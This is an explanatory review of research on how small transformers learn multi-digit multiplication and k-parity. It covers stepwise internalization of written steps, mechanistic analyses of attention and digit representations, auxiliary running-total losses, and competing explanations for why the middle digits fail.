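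Totals modulo 11 or 13 were harder to learn this way than totals modulo 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer can compute totals modulo some composite numbers with a narrower MLP by splitting the problem. For modulo 15, for example, it can track the total modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately and combine the two at the end. They conjecture that this makes such cases easier to learn. This doesn't explain why 16 was easier, because 16 is a power of a single prime and can't be split this way.

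### Learning multiplication from answers alone

The most serious objection to the claim that stepwise internalization makes multiplication learnable is that some small transformers have learned it without any written steps in their training data. Deng and colleagues themselves describe two examples. Shen and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by training it on a mix of shorter and longer multiplications. MathGLM, a family of models trained on arithmetic of varying difficulty, scored 0.56 on five-digit multiplication with 100 million parameters and 0.90 with 2 billion. The 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million examples.

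Wei (2026) reports in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9%. They combined reversed answers, more layers, balanced sampling and a progression from short to long numbers. Reversing the answers can't have been enough by itself, since the no-CoT models of Deng and colleagues also wrote their digits in reverse.

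All three approaches include easier multiplications. These may help a model in much the same way as written steps, because 12 × 4 is both a short problem and a line in the working for 12 × 34. Similarly, in Yao and colleagues' curriculum, two-hop questions about chained facts made four-hop questions easier to learn. Deng and colleagues' no-CoT training failed using only the answers to problems of a single length, in sets of 808,000, so it doesn't show that a small transformer needs to see the steps.

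Deng and colleagues reply that Shen and colleagues' method is specific to arithmetic, whereas stepwise internalization can be applied to any task with written steps. This is a fair point for tasks with no obvious shorter versions, though the GSM8K results show that the method doesn't succeed on every task it can be applied to. Deng and colleagues attribute their failure with 11-digit numbers to the model's limited capacity. But if GPT-2 Small can multiply 14-digit numbers after different training, it probably has enough layers for 11 digits, and the deletion procedure is the more likely cause.

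Wei argues that multiplication is hard for transformers mainly because of how the numbers are arranged. He places two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of one digit from each. A network with 321 parameters then repeatedly updates every cell from its immediate neighbours until the grid stops changing. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error in the test. Transformers given the same grid learned the individual updates perfectly but failed on larger numbers when they had to repeat the updates.

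This is strong evidence that the layout matters, but not much evidence about learning from answers alone. The grid contains every digit product at the start, and the network trained on the correct next state of the grid at random points in the calculation, so it had detailed supervision of the steps. It also keeps its intermediate results in the grid while it works.

### A proof for parity

The experiments show that gradually deleting the written steps can work, but not why it finds solutions that no-CoT training misses. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyze this question for k-parity in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*. The input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of the values at k secret positions, which are the same for every input and which the model has to learn. If k is 4 and the values at the secret positions are −1, +1,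 −1 and −1, the answer is −1.

Answers alone give gradient descent almost no information about which positions matter. Someone who knew three of the four positions could still only guess the answer, because the last value is equally likely to leave the product as it is or reverse it. A partly correct set of positions therefore predicts the answer no better than a wrong one, and when 16 of 30 values count, there are about 145 million possible sets. Huang and colleagues use an earlier theorem that makes this precise. If the gradients contain small errors and the number of examples and steps grows only as a fixed power of n, no method that relies on gradients can do noticeably better than guessing. The difficulty is specific to gradients, since ordinary algebra can find the secret positions from little more than n examples.

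Written steps remove the difficulty by breaking the product into pairs. They multiply the secret values two at a time, then the results two at a time, and so on up to the answer. Each step depends on only two earlier values, and a model can detect such a pair from a reasonable number of examples.

Huang and colleagues then hide the working one level at a time, replacing it with zeros. Their curriculum for k = 16 has four stages:

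| Stage | Intermediate values hidden | What the next layer learns to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 products of two secret values |
| 2 | 8 | 4 products of four |
| 3 | 12 | 2 products of eight |
| 4 | 14 | the answer |

At stage 2, the eight pair products are no longer in the text, but the first layer computes them, so the second layer still has to find only two inputs for each of its products. Every stage is therefore as easy as the first. The curriculum takes log₂k stages, whereas deleting one value at a time would take k − 1. According to the theorem, slightly more than n² examples and adjusting the weights once are enough for each stage, and the remaining error shrinks rapidly as n grows.

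The proof depends on a heavily simplified transformer in which only the attention weights are trained. A fixed function replaces the MLP and turns the average of two values into their product. If the values differ, their average is 0 and the function returns −1. If they match, their average is +1 or −1 and the function returns +1. Fixed gates assign each level of the working to one layer, and an attention mask blocks attention between values on the same level. After every update, the procedure rounds the attention weights to whole numbers, which keeps small errors from building up and protects the layers that have already learned their part. The model has to discover the secret positions, but the setup fixes the order and form of the calculation.

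Deng and colleagues shorten the text with every deletion, while the parity model keeps k − 1 positions after the input and uses them for its hidden intermediate results. In an experiment, a 4-layer version of this simplified model reached 100% accuracy with 30 values, 16 of them secret, after 500 training steps per stage. Its attention settled on the correct two inputs for every product. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a large language model would need another way to divide the written steps into stages, because ordinary reasoning doesn't have the parity problem's tree structure.

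Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer model, deleting the written steps one token at a time from the left. The steps are running parities, which show whether the number of 1s so far among the secret positions is odd or even. After each deletion, the model's first output must account for one more secret position, so the model has to find only one new position per stage. The trained model adds up the values at all the secret positions and applies a fixed function that returns 0 for even totals and 1 for odd ones.

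The trained transformer spreads the calculation over log₂k layers in one proof and computes a single sum in the other. This difference comes largely from the fixed MLP functions, since the first can multiply only two values and the second can handle any total. So neither proof shows whether a transformer that also trains its MLPs would use its depth or its width. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that their model gets the right answer on every possible input, but in their experiments many models failed on unusual totals. They attribute the gap mainly to the MLP, which is given the correct function in the proof but has to learn it from examples in practice.

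## What a model that has internalized multiplication computes

Stepwise internalization can produce a model that multiplies without written steps, but the model's accuracy doesn't show what method it uses. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues looked for the method in a network with 2 layers and 4 attention heads per layer, the simplest they found that could learn to multiply two four-digit numbers through stepwise internalization. They trained it from random weights on 80,800 problems and deleted eight tokens of the written steps per pass. After 13 passes, it answered all 1,000 new problems correctly.

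The same network, trained on the same problems without CoT, got about 1% of answers right, and extending training to 60 passes didn't help. A model with 12 layers and 8 heads did no better. Both no-CoT models got about 80% of the individual digits right, so a typical wrong answer had one or two wrong digits.

### Why an earlier study reported 29%

Deng and colleagues had reported 29% for no-CoT training on four-digit numbers. Bai and colleagues don't discuss the difference, but the two experiments differed in several ways:

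| | Deng and colleagues | Bai and colleagues, small model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text | random weights |
| Layers | 12 | 2 |
| Training problems | 808,000 | 80,800 |
| Length of training | up to 200 passes or 24 hours | 13 passes, extended to 60 |

The number of layers can't be the whole reason, since the 12-layer model of Bai and colleagues also failed. More data is probably not enough by itself either. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) trained a 6-layer model from random weights on a million problems, and it also scored 1% in the usual number format. However, that model wrote the highest digit first, which makes carrying harder. The earlier training on text, the larger network and the longer training remain possible explanations.

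Other models trained without written steps have scored well above 1%. Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 Medium scored 76%. The MathGLM models, whose training included easier arithmetic, scored between 80% and 95% on four-digit numbers.

### Multiplication by columns

Long multiplication works row by row, but Bai and colleagues describe the calculation by columns. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, so that for 12 × 34 the digits a₀ and a₁ are 2 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ are 4 and 3. Column k contains every product of two digits whose positions add up to k:

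sₖ = the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k.

Adding the carry from the previous column, rₖ₋₁, gives a running total, which determines both the answer digit and the next carry:

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

The first column has no incoming carry. For 12 × 34, the calculation is:

| Column | Products | sₖ | Carry in | ĉₖ | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
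| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

From the highest column to the lowest, the digits are 408.

When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the middle column (column 3) has four products, its running total can reach 350, and its carry can reach 35. Because carries pass from column to column, the digit in column 3 depends on ten products and the digit in column 6 on all sixteen. Bai and colleagues use "long-range dependency" to mean that a digit of the answer depends on many input digits, some of them far away in the text.

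### Gathering the products in two layers

Once the model has read the first number and begun the second, each attention head in its first layer attends to just two digits at any position, and the pair varies by position. The second layer then reads from the positions that hold the pairs needed for the next digit of the answer.

Take 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. The model writes the lowest digits first, so after 5 and 6 it has to produce the 9 in column 2. That column contains 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. With a carry of 1 from column 1, the running total is 19. Attention patterns averaged over 1,000 test problems show where the second layer finds the pairs:

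| Position that the second layer reads | Pairs gathered there by the first layer | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ | 3 × 5 |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ | 3 × 1; 1 × 0 |
| b₃ | a₀ and b₁ | 1 × 1 |
| c₀ | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ | 3 × 5; 1 × 1 |

The first two rows supply the products in column 2, and the others supply those in column 1, which the model needs for the carry. It is less clear where the model gets a₀b₀, which has little effect on this digit. Bai and colleagues describe the pattern as a tree, with the answer digit at the root and the input digits at the leaves. They report that the attention patterns form a similar tree for every answer digit.

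An attention head can't multiply two digits because its output is only a weighted average of one vector for each digit, but that average identifies which two digits went into it. The possible outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set made by adding every member of one set to every member of another. They fall into ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and the ten points in each cluster are arranged in the same shape as the clusters themselves. A later part of the network, presumably an MLP, still has to turn the pair of digits into a product, though Bai and colleagues treat the points themselves as the model's representation of the products.

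### Evidence from digit swaps and probes

Attention patterns show which tokens a model attends to, but not how much those tokens affect its output. To measure this effect, Bai and colleagues replaced one input digit at random and recorded how much the logits for each answer digit changed. They used 1,000 problems for each combination of input and answer digit. In the internalized model, replacing an input digit changed the logits for the answer digits that should depend on it. In the no-CoT model, some of these effects were missing for the middle answer digits.

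They also trained linear probes to read the running total ĉₖ from the second layer, after attention and before the MLP. For every column tested, from 2 to 6, the probes were much more accurate on the internalized model than on the other model. This doesn't prove that the internalized model had already added the products, because a probe can add up products that the model has only gathered. But both models had access to the same input digits, and the probes worked well only on the internalized one, so it had done at least some of the computation of ĉₖ by that point.

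Neither test replaces hidden states, so the attention patterns are the main evidence that the model stores products at earlier positions and retrieves them later. Replacing the hidden state at b₂ with the one from another problem would test this claim directly. If the claim is right, the answer should change as though the two products stored there had changed.

### Why the model doesn't repeat the written procedure

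The written steps used in training work row by row. For 8331 × 5015, they compute 8331 × 5 = 41,655 and 8331 × 10 = 83,310, add these to get 124,965, and continue with the remaining digits of 5015. The internalized model instead gathers single pairs of digits and groups them by column. Its attention patterns don't suggest that it computes 41,655 or 124,965, though Bai and colleagues didn't probe for these numbers.

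The model also has too few layers to pass every carry from one column to the next. The probes find the running total in the second layer, which is the last. When the model computes the next digit, its second layer can read only the first layer's output at earlier positions, so it can't read that total. The model can read the digit it wrote, but a 9 could come from a total of 19 or 29. The first layer can't compute all the carries in advance either, because its four heads gather at most four digit pairs at a position, and the carry out of column 3 depends on ten products.

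The model can manage without passing on carries because it has already written the lower digits. The definitions above imply that

ĉₖ = sₖ + sₖ₋₁/10 + sₖ₋₂/100 + … − 0.cₖ₋₁cₖ₋₂…c₀,

where the last term is a decimal fraction made from the digits written so far. For column 2 of 8331 × 5015, the sums are 18, 16 and 5, so the first terms give 18 + 1.6 + 0.05 = 19.65. The digits already written are 6 and 5, and subtracting 0.65 leaves 19. This is a parallel solution, since it adds up all the products at once and never uses a carry.

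This formula fits Bai and colleagues' finding that the second layer reads from the positions of c₀ and c₁ as well as those of the input digits. It also fits their expectation that products from lower columns should matter less, because the formula divides them by 10, 100 and so on. However, they don't give the formula or test whether the model follows it. A 12-layer model like the one Deng and colleagues trained has enough layers to pass on several carries and may use a different method.

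### Digits as waves

The last step is to keep only the final digit of the running total, for example the 9 in 19. The internalized model represents digits in a form that suits this step, similar to the angles that Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition. Bai and colleagues could reconstruct the model's final hidden states from a constant and a few waves. One wave completes a single cycle as the digit goes from 0 to 9, another completes two, and a third alternates between even and odd digits.

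In a plot of the three directions in which the final states varied most, the ten digits formed the corners of a prism with two pentagonal ends. One end held the even digits and the other the odd ones. A digit's place around the pentagon depended on its remainder after division by 5. Knowing this remainder and whether the digit is even or odd is enough to identify it. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2. Adding 10 to a number changes neither property, so 19 and 9 have the same place on the prism. The no-CoT model's states showed no obvious pattern.

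Bai and colleagues fitted these waves and found a median R² of 0.84 for the digit embeddings, 0.95 for the output weights of the last MLP and 0.99 for the final hidden states. Because the fit has six adjustable numbers for only ten digits, random values would score about 0.56 on average, so the embeddings are less wave-like than 0.84 suggests. Adding the remaining waves gives the fit ten adjustable numbers, which can match any ten values, so the resulting R² of 1 is not evidence for the theory.

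### Why the middle digits stay wrong

The no-CoT model learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the digit in column 2. It never learned columns 3 to 6. The lowest digit is easy because it depends on a single product of two digits. The highest depends mostly on the rough size of the two numbers being multiplied. For example, 8331 × 5015 is a little over 8,000 × 5,000 = 40 million, so it begins with 4.

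Other studies found the same pattern. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* that accuracy on a digit falls as more products overlap in its column. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) finds that transformers learn the outer digits fastest even when they multiply a long number by a single digit.

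Once the model of Bai and colleagues got the outer digits right, almost all its remaining error came from the middle digits, and further training didn't reduce it. They conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights improves its predictions. They don't prove why, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. If the digits are random, a model with the correct carry and all but one of the products in a column can guess the answer digit correctly at most 27% of the time. With two products missing, that falls to 14.5%, compared with 10% for guessing with no information. A model that has found only some of the products therefore gains very little from finding one more. In the k-parity problem, an extreme case, a partial set of inputs gives no advantage at all.

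### Training on the running total

If the difficulty is finding all the products at once, a training signal that rewards partial progress should help. Bai and colleagues tested this by attaching a small linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer. At every answer digit, the predictors had to output the running total. The training loss became

prediction error on the answer + λ × average of (predicted total − ĉₖ)²,

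where λ sets the weight of the extra term and the average covers both heads and all eight digits. With this addition, the 2-layer model reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards, finishing with column 5.

The squared error shrinks as the predicted total gets closer to the true one, so it gives partial credit that the answer digit does not. If the true total is 237, a model that misses one product, 3 × 8, and predicts 213 has a smaller error than one that predicts 190, though both totals give the wrong digit.

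The result supports the explanation of why training stalls, but it doesn't show that the model can learn from answers alone. For every problem, the model receives eight running totals, which are intermediate values that the answer doesn't contain. The steps are therefore still supervised, with numbers instead of text. The model learned a method similar but not identical to the internalized model's. It used the same kind of tree, and one of its second-layer heads also attended to all the digits needed for a column at once.

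Models may not learn multiplication if only a small share of their training examples include the steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models learned quickly when every example included the steps, but their accuracy stayed close to 0% throughout next-token prediction training when only a small share did.

*Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, an article from the Data Science Institute at the University of Chicago, where some of the researchers work, claims more than the experiments show. It says that the no-CoT model lacks an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results, and that neither longer training nor a larger model would help. But the network that failed has the same architecture as the two that succeeded. Sixty passes are also too few to rule out that longer training would help, since Wang and colleagues'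 two-hop model needed more than 1,000. The higher scores of GPT-2 Medium and MathGLM show that some larger models learn much more from answers alone.

### Whether distance is the obstacle

Wei disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them in a single pass, not from multiplication itself. He calls such a dependency a mirage if it disappears under another arrangement that also allows simpler rules and better generalization.

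His alternative is the grid of digit products on which his 321-parameter network learned to multiply binary numbers. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one place down and one to the left. In the first column, each value keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes half of the rest down as a carry. Multiplying 3 by 3, or 11 by 11 in binary, takes three steps:

| Step | First column, lowest bit first | Second column |
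|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 2 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |

The result, 1001, is 9 in binary. No cell uses information from beyond its immediate neighbours. The network learned this rule in all ten training runs, and even a version with 81 parameters learned it in three of ten.

The high bits of the product still depend on distant bits of the input, but the information now travels one cell at a time, which takes 4,106 steps for 4,096-bit numbers. Wei doesn't count this gradual movement as long-range dependency, so the disagreement is partly about definitions. A transformer that answers directly can't take thousands of steps before each digit. The grid also supplies every product at the start, in a position that shows which column it belongs to, whereas the no-CoT model, according to Bai and colleagues, fails to gather the right products.

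The experiments also measure different things. Wei's transformers failed on numbers longer than those in training, while the models of Bai and colleagues failed on new problems of the same length. Wei accepts that a transformer reading a line of digits does face long-range dependencies, so his results don't contradict what Bai and colleagues observed, but they count against the broader idea that multiplication must be hard for any network because the product's digits depend on distant inputs.

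Wei also points out that attention can connect any two positions in one step, which makes distance an odd explanation for a transformer's failure. An experiment by Satariyan and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They put a space between adjacent digits in both the question and the answer, and trained only on answers. The spaces roughly double the distance between digits, yet accuracy on four-digit numbers rose from 1% to 89%. Two other runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%. The comparison relies on a single run without spaces, but the gap is large. Together with the success of the running-total loss, it suggests that the main obstacle is the number of products the model has to combine before its predictions improve, not the distance between digits.

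It is less clear why the spaces help. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that without them, the hidden state at each answer digit has to both represent that digit and predict the next one, while the hidden state at a space only has to predict the next digit. But the spaces also give the model about twice as many positions at which to compute, and may make it easier to line up the digits. Putting spaces only in the question or only in the answer would help separate these explanations.

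### Carries in a model trained only on answers

The model with spaces writes the highest digit first, so it can't use the answer's lower digits to avoid computing carries. Satariyan and colleagues found signs of the carries in its hidden states. At the space before each middle digit, the states formed a ring, and a state's position around the ring after the fourth of the six layers depended on the carry into that digit's column.

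They then used activation patching, which Bai and colleagues had not used. They paired problems with incoming carries of 5 and 10 in column 3. In nearly all pairs, the products in that column had the same sum. They then copied the state at the space before that column's answer digit from one problem to the other. The digit changed to the one that the other carry would give in 46% of cases when they copied the state after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Because the sums matched, the state could hold either the carry or the running total that includes it. Either way, the model had computed an intermediate value and used it, although it was never shown that value in training.

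The carry into column 4 reached that column's digit less directly. Changing the state before the digit had no effect until after the fifth layer, and then worked in only 15% of cases. In the third and fourth layers, changing the state at the space before the next higher digit worked in 36 to 39% of cases. The model writes that higher digit first, and computing it requires the same carry. The model's remaining errors were mostly in the middle columns, and the wrong digits were almost always off by one, as they would be if the carry were too high or too low by one.
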